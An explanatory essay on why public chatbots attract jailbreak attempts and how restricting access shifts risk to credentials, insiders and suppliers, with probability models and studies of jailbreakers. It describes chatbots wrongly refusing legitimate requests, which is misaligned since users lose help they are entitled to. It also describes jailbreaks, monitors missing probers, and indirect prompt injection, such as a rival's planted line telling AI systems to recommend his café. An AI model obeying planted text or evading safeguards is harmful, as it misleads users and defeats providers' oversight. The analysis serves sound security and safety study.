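# Why public chatbots attract attempts to elicit prohibited behaviour, and how restricting access changes the threat

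## Public chatbots, restricted systems and the ways each can be attacked

A chatbot is a program that holds a conversation in ordinary language. The best known, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, run on large language models. Developers train these AI models on vast amounts of text, and the models compose an answer piece by piece by predicting what should come next. At least 700 million people use a leading AI system every week, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Some of them try to make the system produce something that its provider prohibits.

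A *public chatbot* is one that anyone can use, either free or through an ordinary subscription. A *restricted system* admits only people or organisations that its provider or owner has approved, such as a bank's security team or a defence ministry's analysts.

Bengio and colleagues also distinguish the *model* from the *system*. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system in which OpenAI combines several models with a chat window, content processing, web access and links to other applications. The distinction matters for security because some protections are part of the model wherever it is used, while others are in the surrounding software, where a provider can add them, loosen them or leave them out for a particular customer.

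### What providers forbid, and how they enforce it

A *usage policy* is a provider's set of rules on what people may use its system for. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in the version effective from 20 November 2026, prohibit weapons development, malicious hacking, fraud and the sexual exploitation of children. They also prohibit real-money gambling, academic dishonesty and political campaigning, much of which is lawful in many countries. OpenAI's help page *Political Campaigning Restrictions* defines political campaigning as campaign messaging at scale for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure. The rules also differ between companies. Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, which governs the Claude models, bans erotic chats, while OpenAI has no general ban on sexually explicit text, though it bans sexual violence, non-consensual intimate content and anything that sexualises minors. "Prohibited"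 therefore means prohibited by a particular provider, and another provider may allow the same request.

*Probing* means trying to obtain output that the usage policy forbids, whatever the motive. OpenAI and Anthropic both forbid the attempt as well as the result. OpenAI bans "unsolicited safety testing", and Anthropic bans attempts to get around its restrictions without prior authorisation, so a student who tries to fool a chatbot out of curiosity breaks the same rule as a fraudster.

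A harmless example is a café owner who asks a chatbot to write twenty five-star reviews of her café, each in the voice of a different customer. Anthropic's usage policy prohibits fake reviews, so a chatbot that follows the policy will decline and may offer to draft a note inviting real customers to leave reviews.

*Safeguards* are the measures that produce such a refusal, or that catch the request if the model doesn't refuse. To train a model to refuse, developers have people rate its answers, then adjust it towards the kind of answer that people rate highly. They also devise attacks and train the model to withstand them. Neither method is guaranteed to work, because developers can train only against failures they have examples of. Bengio and colleagues describe the result as a "cat and mouse" game, in which attackers keep finding weaknesses and developers keep patching the ones they learn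 about.

A provider can place *classifiers* around the model. These are smaller AI systems that check requests or answers and block those they classify as harmful. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a paper from Anthropic, describes a pair of them, one for the incoming request and one for the answer as the model writes it. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, replaced the pair with a classifier that reads the answer together with the request, then reduced the computation needed by checking in two stages. The first check uses little computation and runs on every exchange, while a more demanding check runs only on the exchanges that the first one flags, about a tenth of all traffic in one version. Engineers can make the first check very sensitive because the exchanges it flags are checked again rather than refused.

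Filters of this kind produce *false positives*, harmless requests or users that they wrongly flag as harmful. When Cunningham and colleagues ran their final system silently alongside Anthropic's real traffic, it flagged 0.05% of that traffic, compared with 0.38% for the 2025 design. Real traffic includes some real attempts, so the share flagged by mistake is presumably somewhat lower. These classifiers also cover only help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so they would not flag a request for fake café reviews.

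Account monitoring works more slowly. The provider looks for signs of misuse in how people use the service, and acts against the customer rather than blocking a single answer. Anthropic may warn a user, or slow, limit, suspend or close the account. OpenAI can also withdraw access, and lets people appeal. Bengio and colleagues note that some misuse is hard to detect, and that enforcement can get in the way of useful safety research.

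Safeguards never match the rules exactly. Anthropic acknowledges that a real-time block does not by itself show that a user broke the policy. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which draws on two years of government testing, also records malicious requests that models answered directly, so a person probing a model can succeed without having to trick it.

### Jailbreaks and hidden instructions

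A *jailbreak* is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. The word comes from iPhone owners who removed Apple's limits on their own phones. If the café owner finds a phrasing that gets her the twenty reviews but works for nothing else, she has found a narrow jailbreak. A *universal jailbreak* unlocks a whole class of prohibited outputs. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on the UK AI Security Institute's testing, Davies compares it to a recipe that repeatedly yields harmful and accurate information, unlike a prompt that gets a model to say something toxic once.

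Cunningham and colleagues use the 2025 paper's definition of a universal jailbreak, which is a strategy that works consistently on a majority of the target questions in one field. In their own tests, they set eight questions and counted a high-risk weakness when one strategy got answers to more than five of them, with each answer scoring at least half as high as an unprotected model's. They also kept a stricter count of strategies that got answers to all eight. A claim that nobody has found a universal jailbreak for some system therefore depends a good deal on which of these standards the testers used.

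The time needed to find a jailbreak varies widely. Testers at the UK AI Security Institute took ten minutes on one leading system, using a weakness that was already public, and more than seven hours on another released six months later. Both tests involved requests about biological misuse, one of the most heavily defended areas. The testers were specialists, and the institute expects a novice to need far longer. Once someone has found a jailbreak, though, anyone with access to the chatbot may be able to use it until the provider fixes the weakness.

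In the attacks described so far, the attacker is also the user. In *indirect prompt injection*, an outsider hides instructions in text that the system reads while working for a legitimate user, such as a web page, an email or a shared file. Suppose the café owner asks the chatbot to summarise what local food sites write about her, and a rival has planted a line on one of those sites telling AI systems to recommend the rival's café instead. The model receives both her request and the page as text, and it has no reliable way to distinguish instructions it should follow from text it should only summarise. Bengio and colleagues collected the prompt injection success rates that developers reported for major models released between May 2024 and August 2025, and found them falling but still relatively high. The risk is greater when the system is an *agent*, meaning that it can send messages, run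 code or make purchases on its user's behalf, because a planted instruction can then lead to an action rather than only a bad summary.

### Levels of access

Five levels cover most of the range from wide open to nearly sealed.

| Level of access | Who can type to the system | What the operator knows about them | Who else can reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open to anyone | Anyone with an internet connection | Little: perhaps an email address, and what they type | Authors of pages and files that users have it read; password thieves |
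| Paid account | Anyone who can pay | Payment details and a record of use | The same people, plus buyers of resold or stolen accounts |
| Vetted organisation | People whom the approved customer lets in | The organisation, its stated purpose and its contract; often less about each person | Authors of outside documents; thieves of the customer's access keys; its contractors and cloud hosts |
| One company's staff | Employees and contractors with a company login | Name, job and employment record | Anyone who can get an email or file in front of the system; thieves of staff logins; software suppliers |
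| Isolated government network | Cleared staff at authorised terminals | Background check, role and reason for access | Authors of material that staff bring in; suppliers of the model, the hardware and the updates |

Public chatbots occupy the first two levels. Requiring payment makes only a limited difference. A card number ties an account to a cardholder, but Anthropic's bans on stolen payment methods and unauthorised resale suggest that the cardholder is not always the user.

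Whether a system is restricted depends on whether anyone checks customers before letting them in, not on whether they have a business contract. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) apply to individuals, with separate business terms for ChatGPT Enterprise and for its programming interface, through which other firms build its models into their own products. Anthropic similarly distinguishes between individual and commercial plans. OpenAI once reviewed the applications that developers built on its models before they could go live. In October 2022 it let developers proceed without waiting for approval. On 9 November, three weeks before it released ChatGPT, it stopped requiring them to register applications and relied on monitoring for violations. Its 2026 policy requires prior approval for some groups, including police, intelligence and national security users and firms that pass on direct access to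 its models.

As access narrows from an open chatbot to an isolated network, fewer people can type prompts and the operator knows more about them. Some outsiders always have another way in, though who they are changes with the system. Documents can carry injected instructions into any system that reads outside text. Anyone who holds credentials, such as passwords or access keys, can pass for an approved user. An *insider*, a person with legitimate access who misuses it or passes it on, does not need to steal credentials. Suppliers often have access that does not appear on any list of approved users. Even a network with no internet connection has to take in material to be useful, such as reports to summarise, software updates or a new version of the model.

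### What an access restriction consists of

Operators build a restriction from some mixture of identity checks, contract terms, limits on purpose, network isolation and logging.

An identity check establishes who is asking for access, and can range from confirming that a company exists to requiring a security clearance. It only verifies identity at the time of the check, and the login can later pass to someone else. Contract terms give the operator grounds to cut off or sue a customer who breaks them. This is some deterrent to a firm with a reputation to protect, but has very little effect on a thief who never signed the contract.

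Access can be limited to a particular purpose. OpenAI may grant a partner an exception to some of its rules after considering the partner, the proposed use, the safeguards and the partner's commitments to comply. The exception applies only to that partner and use, under those conditions. Anthropic may likewise tailor its restrictions in contracts with certain government customers if it judges that the contract and the safeguards adequately address the possible harms. Purpose is hard to judge from a request, because a request to find a flaw in software reads much the same whether the user means to repair the flaw or exploit it.

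Network isolation stops strangers from sending anything to the system directly. But the provider cannot reach the network either, so the owner has to monitor accounts, and a fix for a newly discovered jailbreak arrives only when someone physically brings it in.

Logging records who asked for what, but does not block any requests by itself. It may well deter an employee who knows her name is on the record, and it gives investigators evidence to use afterwards if the operator keeps the logs and someone reads them.

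### Who may use a model, and what it will do for them

The phrase "restricted model" can mean that few people may use the model, or that the model will do little for those who use it. A company can make these decisions separately, for example by limiting an assistant to its own staff while leaving every refusal in place. Anthropic applies its policy to businesses and to customers who reach Claude through cloud providers, as well as to individuals. *Trusted access* schemes give vetted users a model with fewer safeguards in a sensitive field, so the model can answer an approved user's question but refuse the same question from someone else. Anthropic takes applications for two such programmes, one for cybersecurity and one for the life sciences.

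Neither limits on who can use a model nor trained refusals hold for long with open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run. The developer cannot choose the users, and the UK AI Security Institute finds that basic techniques remove the refusals cheaply.

A trusted-access system may see few jailbreaks because its users can get what they need by asking, so a low count would not show that its defences are strong. A stolen login to such a system is also more useful to an attacker than a stolen login to the public version, because the attacker has fewer safeguards to bypass.

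The first question is why public chatbots attract probing. The cause could be the number of users, the kind of people who use them, or how little effort and money an attempt takes. The second is whether restricting access removes the threat or shifts it to documents, credentials, suppliers and insiders. The answer may differ between attackers. A restriction might end almost all casual probing and still leave a foreign intelligence service with a short list of people worth bribing, deceiving or hacking.

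## What the number of users and the attackers' incentives predict

Public chatbots may attract so much probing simply because so many people use them. If one user in ten thousand tries to break the rules, a service with a billion users has a hundred thousand people trying. Such estimates rest on assumptions that sometimes fail.

### From users to successes

Let *N* be the number of users in a given week, *q* the share of them who probe, *k* the number of attempts each prober makes, and *p* the chance that a single attempt succeeds. The expected number of successes that week is

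*N* × *q* × *k* × *p*.

A single attempt fails with chance 1 − *p*. If the attempts are independent, the chance that all of them fail is 1 − *p* multiplied by itself once for every attempt, and there are *Nqk* attempts. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)^(*Nqk*).

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a developer conference in September 2026 that 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT every week, according to Engadget's *OpenAI Dev Day 2026* (2026). The next three numbers are assumptions, chosen to keep the arithmetic simple. If one user in 10,000 tries to elicit prohibited behaviour, each of them makes ten attempts a week, and one attempt in 100,000 succeeds, then 120,000 people make 1.2 million attempts a week, and 12 succeed on average. The chance of a week with no success is about six in a million.

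A restricted system with 10,000 users and the same rates has one prober, who makes ten attempts. The expected number of successes is 0.0001 a week, or about one every 190 years.

Charging for access makes a much smaller difference. More than 100 million people pay for ChatGPT, according to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026). If OpenAI closed the free version and the paying users probed at the assumed rates, there would still be about one successful attempt a week.

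These figures are not forecasts, because theory of this kind can give the direction of an effect but not its size. If *q*, *k* and *p* are each ten times too low, ChatGPT has 12,000 successes a week; if each is ten times too high, it has one in about 83 weeks. The comparison between the two systems is more reliable, because *q*, *k* and *p* cancel out when they are the same for both. ChatGPT then has 120,000 times as many successes because it has 120,000 times as many users.

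The formula also gives every attempt the same chance of success, but some prompts work far better than others. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use a more general version in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. Each prompt has its own "elicitation probability", the chance that the model's answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. The chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ), where *p*₁ to *p*ₙ are the elicitation probabilities of the *n* prompts.

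To test their methods, Jones and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, had an AI model write 100,000 requests about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They measured how likely various Claude models were to give a particular harmful answer. Much of the risk often came from a few unusually effective prompts, but the total risk could be high even when no single prompt was likely to work, because many small chances added up. They also found that a prompt the model usually refuses can sometimes get a useful answer if the user keeps sending it.

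### Copied prompts and skilled users

Real attempts are not independent, because people copy prompts from each other. Suppose that ChatGPT's 1.2 million weekly attempts contain only 10,000 different prompts, each used 120 times, and that all copies of a prompt succeed or fail together. The expected number of successes is still 12 a week, but the chance of at least one success in a given week falls from near certainty to about 10%, because successes now come in batches of 120. Real attempts presumably fall between this case and full independence, since a model can answer the same prompt differently on different occasions.

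People also share prompts that work. If one in a hundred of the 120,000 probers hears of a new jailbreak and tries it once, and it works half the time, that adds 600 successes. The total then depends mostly on how quickly the news spreads and how quickly the provider fixes the weakness, neither of which appears in the formula. Publicity also helps the provider, whose staff can read the forums where people share jailbreaks. A jailbreak that its finder keeps secret will produce fewer successes each week but may last much longer.

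The comparison with a restricted system also assumed that vetted users behave like the public. They probably probe less, since the operator knows who they are and they have a job or a contract to lose, but those who do probe may be more skilled. At the assumed rates, all 10,000 vetted users together would succeed only once a week. A single specialist who makes 1,000 attempts, each with a 1% chance of success, can expect ten successes, so an estimate based only on the number of users can greatly understate the risk from a restricted system.

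The count also does not measure harm, so a batch of fake café reviews counts as much as working instructions for a weapon. If the restricted system is also more capable, each successful attack on it may do more harm.

### The monitoring problem

A provider doesn't have to prevent every attempt if it can find the people who make them. Suppose its monitor catches 95% of probers and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. Both rates are fairly generous assumptions.

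| In one week | Public chatbot | Restricted system |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 1.2 billion | 10,000 |
| Probers | 120,000 | 1 |
| Probers flagged | 114,000 | About 1 |
| Other users flagged | About 1.2 million | About 10 |
| Share of flags that are correct | About 9% | About 9% |
| Time to review every flag, at ten minutes each | About 219,000 hours | Under 2 hours |

Most of the flags are wrong even though the monitor is accurate, because other users outnumber probers by 9,999 to one. A very small share of an enormous group is larger than nearly all of a tiny one. If the monitor catches a share *s* of probers and wrongly flags a share *f* of other users, the share of flags that are correct is

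*sq* / (*sq* + *f*(1 − *q*)).

Both systems have the same 9% because this expression does not include the number of users. One person can review the restricted system's list in a morning, while the public chatbot's list would require about 5,500 full-time reviewers. The restricted system's reviewer also has more information, since she can look up a user's job or ask the user's manager what the request was for.

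The operator of a public chatbot has to let software make most of these decisions, and if the penalty is a closed account, 1.2 million users a week would wrongly lose theirs. The operator can make the monitor less sensitive, but it would then miss more than the 6,000 probers a week who already escape. The operator can also add a second check, as Cunningham and colleagues did for single exchanges with their two-stage classifiers. For half the flags to be correct, the share of users wrongly flagged would have to fall about tenfold, to just under 0.01%, while the share of probers caught stayed the same.

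Good vetting can make the remaining probers harder to catch. If only one vetted user in 100,000 probes, the restricted system still produces about ten false flags a week, but only about one correct flag every ten weeks. A reviewer who has cleared a hundred innocent colleagues in a row may well stop looking closely. The one real prober could also be among those most able to avoid detection, in which case the 95% catch rate doesn't apply to that person.

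### The leak problem

Few people need to steal access to a chatbot that is open to everyone. Once an operator restricts a system, though, every approved user has something that outsiders want and cannot get for themselves. Let *M* be the number of people with access, and *r* the chance that any one of them leaks it or loses it to a thief in a given year. If these events are independent, the chance of at least one leak in the year is

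1 − (1 − *r*)^*M*.

Suppose that *r* is 0.0005, or one leak a year for every 2,000 people with access. With 500 approved users, the chance of a leak in a year is 22%. With 10,000, it is 99%. The chance passes 50% at about 1,400 users, a small number for a scheme that admits whole companies. It also grows with time, reaching 71% over five years for the 500 users.

At the rates assumed earlier, the same 10,000 people would produce about five leaks a year and 0.005 successful jailbreaks. The rates are invented, but their combined error would have to be about a thousandfold for jailbreaks to outnumber leaks. On these assumptions, an operator who has restricted a system should worry more about stolen logins and careless colleagues than about approved users trying to jailbreak the model.

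This formula needs some of the same corrections as the first one. People at the same firm often share a login system and suppliers, so a single theft can expose all of them, and the number of organisations may then matter more than the number of people. The risk also varies from person to person. Someone with a 20% chance of having their access stolen in a year adds as much risk as about 450 people at the assumed rate, and attackers have a strong incentive to look for that person. Removing a few careless users could therefore reduce the risk more than removing hundreds of careful ones.

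### Why attackers favour widely used systems

Attackers also choose their targets, and the economics of internet crime can help explain how. Security specialists often say that a defence is only as strong as its weakest link. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011) starts from the observation that most internet users have weak links, yet a majority of them appear to get through each year unharmed.

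Their explanation is that someone who attacks people en masse has to make a profit on average, so an attack that looks easy against one person can lose money when tried on everyone. Knowing the name of a customer's dog might open an occasional bank account, because some people use it as a password, but finding out the dogs' names for a million people would cost far more than the information is worth. Herley (2016), in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, adds that mass attackers need either techniques that stay affordable as the number of targets grows or an efficient way to find worthwhile targets in a large population.

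The blogger lucavauda, in *Failure got cheap*, summarises a toy model by Carlini and colleagues. In the model, the value of an attack equals the profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of finding the weakness and building the attack. That cost is the same whether the attack reaches ten people or ten million, so a widely used target is more profitable.

Indirect prompt injection fits this model closely. Suppose it costs a criminal $20,000 to develop a hidden instruction that works on a particular assistant, one user in 1,000 eventually has the assistant read it, and each victim is worth $5 to the criminal. The attack brings in $6 million if the assistant has 1.2 billion users, but only $50 if it has 10,000. The criminal therefore has no financial reason to attack the smaller assistant unless each of its ten victims is worth more than $2,000.

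The model also suggests that a chatbot could easily lose the protection it gets from having few users. Carlini and colleagues argue that language models could make it much cheaper to find and exploit weaknesses, and that attackers would then turn to the thousands of niche applications that were not previously worth the effort. In the example, the small assistant becomes a profitable target once the attack costs less than $50.

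Someone who wants a chatbot to write malware may prefer a popular one because it is free and easy to reach, and because other people have already posted prompts to try, even though he gains nothing directly from its billion other users. If he would rather buy a jailbreak than find one, sellers also have a reason to target popular systems, where a working jailbreak has more potential customers. Criminals already buy and sell conventional attacks. Allodi (2018) studied the economics of how attackers adopt new attacks by infiltrating a prominent Russian cybercrime market, where he could see the full range of services on offer.

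According to an older argument about software, the market-share argument, criminals write malicious programs for the most common operating system because it has the most potential victims. According to another, the monoculture argument, when most computers run the same software, one flaw exposes nearly all of them. Something similar may happen with language models, since many firms build their products on a few of the same models, and a jailbreak for one product may work on another.

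Restricting access to a system could also be less effective if the public can use the same model elsewhere. An attacker can practise on the public version for as long as he likes and try only the finished prompt on the restricted one, so the restricted system's operator sees a single, successful attempt. How much this helps the attacker depends on how similar the two versions' safeguards are.

### Why a scarce system may attract stronger attackers

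*The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* separates scalable attacks, which take almost the same effort however many people are attacked, from targeted ones, which take effort for each person. Scalable attacks reach vastly more people, so a targeted attacker can compensate only by picking victims worth much more than average. This requires the value to be visible and concentrated in a few places.

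A restricted AI system can meet both conditions. If a provider announces that it is withholding a model because the model is unusually good at breaking into computers, it tells everyone that access is valuable. By admitting only a few hundred people, it also makes each of their logins worth considerable effort to steal. The restriction puts off curious teenagers and petty fraudsters, who have a free alternative, but has much less effect on an intelligence service that specifically wants this model. Such a service doesn't need to make a profit, and it can spend months targeting one employee.

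Herley's argument applies to financially motivated crime against ordinary internet users. Attackers' need to make money gives a bank some protection against fraud at scale, but it does not stop a person who only wants to cause harm. Herley accepts the older rule, that a defender must protect against every attack, for high-assurance settings, where failure would be very serious. A restricted system with dangerous capabilities is such a setting, and the leak formula applies to it because one failure among *M* people is enough for a leak. One failure is also enough to cause serious harm when a single answer from a public chatbot could help someone cause mass casualties.

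### The case for structured access

*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) makes a general argument for controlling how people reach AI systems. Shevlane describes a trained model as both information, which people can copy, and a tool, which they can use. A developer who hands over the information loses control of the tool. By keeping the model on its own servers, the developer can let people use it without giving them what they would need to copy or alter it.

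Shevlane thinks that developers cannot get the same result by publishing only part of a model. Microsoft researchers tried this with the chatbot DialoGPT, whose output they considered often offensive. They released the model without the last piece of code it needed to produce text. Users who found a substitute for that code online could then generate any text the model was able to produce, while other users could generate none, so no version of the release would have allowed only the good uses.

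The measures he recommends affect different terms in the first formula. Vetting users lowers *N* and probably *q*. Request quotas limit *k*, and safeguards in the model or filters on its output lower *p*. Monitoring lets the developer shut out people who break the rules, and the developer can also withdraw a capability that turns out to be dangerous. He also suggests tiers of access, which trusted-access schemes now provide.

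This kind of control also limits the damage from a leak. A login may be as likely to be stolen as a copy of the model, but an operator can cancel the login once it notices the theft. It cannot recall the copy, which the thief can pass on and modify.

Structured access, in Shevlane's sense, covers public chatbots such as ChatGPT as well as restricted systems, because OpenAI keeps ChatGPT on servers it controls. His argument is strongest against releasing models for anyone to download. It supports vetting as one more control, but it doesn't settle how many people a developer should admit. When he wrote, OpenAI was discouraging outside developers from building open-ended chatbots on GPT-3, an earlier language model, but it released ChatGPT before the end of that year.

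Critics object that structured access concentrates power in developers, who may have commercial reasons for their choices. Shevlane replies that governments or independent bodies could set the rules for access, and that distributing a technology widely does not automatically spread power. He points out that if handcuffs became widely available, the police would benefit most, because they have the legal authority to use them. Unrestricted access therefore need not be more democratic, but a company's own list of approved customers could still be unfair, which is partly why he wants outside oversight.

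### Whether restriction hides flaws

Shevlane does not discuss a different objection, that fewer users find fewer flaws. If one attempt in 100,000 reveals a particular weakness, then at the assumed rates ChatGPT's users would find it in about 14 hours, while the restricted system's single prober would need about 190 years. The public chatbot's provider therefore has a chance to learn of the weakness and fix it, but the weakness stays in the restricted system until a more determined attacker arrives or the provider releases the model more widely.

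A record with no successful attacks is therefore weak evidence that a defence is strong. The restricted system's prober makes 520 attempts a year. If all of them fail, each attempt's true chance of success could still be nearly 0.6%, since at that rate a run of 520 failures would happen about one time in twenty. At the same rate, an intruder who made 1,000 attempts with a stolen login could expect five or six successes. Jones and colleagues likewise point out that a model may behave safely in a small pre-release test and still give out dangerous information once it handles billions of requests.

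A provider can pay testers to make the attempts that its users do not. Specialists such as those at the UK AI Security Institute should find weaknesses far faster than novices would. The provider can also automate the work. Shevlane suggests that developers give outside researchers controlled access, which lets them study how a model works without taking a copy of it. If a provider relies on the public instead, some of the people who find a flaw will use it before the provider notices.

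Jones and colleagues try to predict failures that their tests are too small to find. They measure the elicitation probabilities of 100 to 1,000 prompts, look at how quickly the highest ones rise as the sample grows, and extend the trend to forecast the probability for the most effective prompt among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time. It was too low, and so understated the risk, 34% of the time.

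This method would let a provider learn a good deal about a model before opening it to the public, but it assumes that future prompts resemble the ones in the test. Jones and colleagues studied attackers who do not adapt, and they acknowledge that real attackers may change their prompts in response to the model. They also tested deployments of at most a thousand times the size of the sample, far short of the billions of requests that a public chatbot receives. A provider can buy or simulate a very large number of attempts, but it is harder to reproduce the variety of a billion people, some of whom will try things that no tester thought of.

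## Interviews and experiments with people who try to break the rules

A few researchers have asked people why they probe chatbots, and others have given volunteers a forbidden task and watched what they did. AI companies and the British government have also sponsored contests with cash prizes. The participants are enthusiasts, ordinary users and specialists, and none has admitted to being a criminal.

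### Why enthusiasts probe

Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2025), in *Summon a demon and bind it*, interviewed 28 people known for getting language models to misbehave. The interviews took place in December 2022 and January 2023, within weeks of ChatGPT's release. The researchers first approached the people who were most active in online discussions of jailbreaks, then asked each interviewee to suggest others. The interviewees included scientists, software engineers, an artist, a game designer and someone who did the inventory at a cannabis farm. The researchers also approached twelve people who were not men, but only four agreed to take part.

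The interviews lasted just under an hour on average, and the researchers asked participants to demonstrate an attack on a live model if they were willing. They used *grounded theory*, which builds an explanation from what people say instead of testing a hypothesis. They labelled more than 2,000 passages, sorted the labels into 16 groups, and stopped recruiting when new interviews added little. This method identifies motives well but does not reliably show how common they are, so the paper mostly avoids exact counts. In its findings, "most" means more than 14 of the 28 participants, and "many" means 7 to 13.

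Most participants attacked models because it was fun. One man described a trance of trial and error in which he could spend an hour or two on something he hadn't meant to look into. Another challenged his friends and family to get a model to suggest crimes or explain how to raise the dead. Nobody can use instructions for raising the dead, so at least some people who ask for forbidden output have no use for it. Curiosity about what the models could do was a closely related motive.

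Many participants also worried about safety. They thought the public would trust these systems too much if nobody broke them openly, and one wanted people to see that OpenAI's chief executive did not have his models under control. They disagreed about which harms mattered. Several doubted that offensive language, which got most of the press attention, was the most serious problem. Misinformation and automated hacking were among the harms they brought up most often.

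Status also mattered to many of them. One participant had asked ChatGPT to rewrite a rap song in the style of *The Canterbury Tales*, and about 100,000 people saw the result. For this group, profit mostly meant a salary or the hope of one. Some belonged to a company's *red team*, which attacks a system on its owner's behalf to find weaknesses, and one said he was doing it in the hope of being hired.

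Nearly all these motives make a public chatbot a more attractive target than a private one. A curious person can try it for free, and a screenshot impresses more people when it shows a chatbot they use themselves. An employee may be just as curious about her company's private assistant, but she can't show off the results without identifying herself to her employer.

All the participants said they had no interest in doing harm or breaking the law, but Inie and colleagues acknowledge that people would be unlikely to confess to a researcher. The study also recruited people who shared their jailbreaks openly, and then made the absence of malice part of its definition of the activity. A fraudster with a working prompt has good reason to keep quiet about it, and so would not have been on the researchers' list. The interviews therefore establish that harmless probers exist, but can't be used to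 estimate their share of all probers.

People with harmless motives can still cause harm. One participant noticed that outsiders could manipulate a website that generated illustrated children's stories. He didn't attack it himself, but he explained the weakness to someone else. That person attacked the site, and it began producing pictures of beheadings.

### From a dozen people to a large online community

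One interviewee guessed that the scene consisted of at most a dozen active people on Twitter, who riffed on each other's ideas. Others used Reddit and the chat services Discord and Slack, where professional red teamers had an invitation-only group. Participants were careful to credit each other's prompts. Even members of company red teams developed their methods by copying what people posted on Twitter. Developers could read the same posts, and participants saw attacks stop working from one week to the next. Only one participant recalled being criticised for publicising jailbreaks, and that happened once.

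By 2023, a research team led by Liu had taken 78 prompts from the website Jailbreak Chat for a study that Inie and colleagues cite.

Pliny the Liberator is a prominent jailbreaker of more recent years. The podcast Latent Space interviewed him and John V, a fellow jailbreaker. The episode description, *Jailbreaking AGI*, credits Pliny with jailbreaking every leading model. He also publishes prompts for others to use. The two belong to BT6, a collective of 28 people who present themselves as ethical hackers, and John V co-founded a Discord server with 40,000 members. These claims are promotional, and a membership figure includes people who joined once and never came back.

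The description also compares restricting a model in the name of safety to a lobotomy, which suggests a principled objection to the safeguards themselves, a motive the 2022 interviews barely mentioned. A polite explanation from the provider, or even a reward, will not stop someone who holds this view. BT6 declines work if the resulting data can't be made public, and Pliny turned down a challenge from Anthropic.

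Even if all 40,000 members used ChatGPT every week, they would make up only one in 30,000 of its users. Most probing may therefore come from people who have never heard of Pliny and wouldn't call what they do jailbreaking.

### Ordinary users who have met a refusal

Grosse and Ebert (2025), in *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*, surveyed a much more ordinary group: British adults who used a chatbot at least once a week. They screened 3,270 adults, chosen to match the British population by age, gender and ethnicity, and just over a third used chatbots that often. In June and July 2024 they asked these regular users detailed questions, and kept 906 sets of answers.

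A chatbot had refused a task for 351 of the regular users, and 231 of these had tried to get the answer anyway. That is about a quarter of regular users and two-thirds of those who had met a refusal. Entertainment was a reason for 121 of them, exploring the chatbot's limits for 129 and wanting specific information for 120. About a hundred gave more than one reason. Women were 42% of the sample but only 26% of those who had tried, and people who considered themselves good with chatbots were more likely to have tried.

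Grosse and Ebert count all of this as jailbreaking, though they question whether the word suits people who are mostly exploring a new technology. Some of these people weren't after anything forbidden. One was writing a book with the help of a chatbot that refused to describe a gory scene, and another was sure the chatbot had misunderstood a harmless request. Suppose the café owner asks for help replying to a fake review, and the chatbot refuses because it misinterprets this as a request to write one. If she rewords her request, Grosse and Ebert would count her as a jailbreaker in their survey, although she has broken no rule.

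The survey could also miss people who pasted in a jailbreak at the start and got an answer straight away, because only respondents who reported a refusal were asked whether they had tried to get past one. Some respondents may have mistaken a technical fault for a refusal, as 47 of them said they had noticed an error message.

Even so, the result suggests that the earlier assumption of one prober per 10,000 users a week was low. If each of the 231 had tried only once, and within the past year, about one regular user in 200 would be trying in an average week, about 50 times the assumed rate. Much of the extra probing is probably mild, such as getting a chatbot to write a gory scene rather than asking it for help with a weapon, so the count depends heavily on whether it includes people like the novelist.

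In a survey of 95 people for *LLMs are Vulnerable to Malicious Requests with Indistinguishable Intent* (2026), two-thirds said a chatbot had refused a request they considered legitimate. As the paper points out, this figure does not measure how often filters make mistakes, because someone who has made thousands of requests would answer yes after a single bad refusal. One of the paper's test questions shows why such refusals are hard to avoid. A user asks for common gaslighting tactics, ways of making someone doubt their own judgement, because she suspects somebody is using them on her. A manipulator could send the same message, and the useful answer would be the same for both.

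Chatbots refuse some requests from people who are talking to them about their mental health. For *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026), researchers interviewed six people who had experienced this and asked ten mental health professionals how they interpreted such cases. People refused in this situation are unlikely to see themselves as attackers if they rephrase their request.

How a chatbot refuses a request affects how people feel about the refusal. In the experiment reported in *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), how the model responded accounted for about 22% of the variation in participants' ethical judgements of it, while the user's intent accounted for 0.04%. Participants liked full compliance best and preferred a refusal with an explanation to a flat one. The experiment measured opinions and did not test whether a better explanation would stop people from trying again.

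Restricting access does not by itself remove this motive. An employee whose company assistant refuses a reasonable request has the same reason to reword it that a member of the public would have. A trusted-access scheme should remove much of the motive, since its users get fewer refusals.

### What people without expertise can do

*Don't Listen To Me* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people could get past a chatbot's refusals. The researchers recruited 92 people through social media and word of mouth and asked them to get ChatGPT to write a believable fake news story. The model was GPT-3.5, now several generations old. All the participants had used ChatGPT before. Half rated their knowledge of jailbreaking at five or less out of ten, and the researchers called them novices. Participants could try as many times as they liked and stop whenever they wanted, and each received a $15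 gift card whatever the outcome. The researchers scored each answer from 0, for a refusal, to 3, for a detailed response.

Of the 46 novices, 39 simply asked for the story, compared with 11 of the 46 self-rated experts. This never worked. About half the novices then made small changes to the request, which didn't work either. Some got only refusals, but others went on to find prompts that produced a detailed story. The experts got high scores more often and were more likely to succeed several times.

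However, the novices' prompts were more varied. The experts tended to imitate jailbreaks they already knew, while the novices, who had seen no examples, came up with some approaches that the researchers had not found in existing collections. This somewhat supports the idea that a large, inexperienced public will try things that specialists do not think of.

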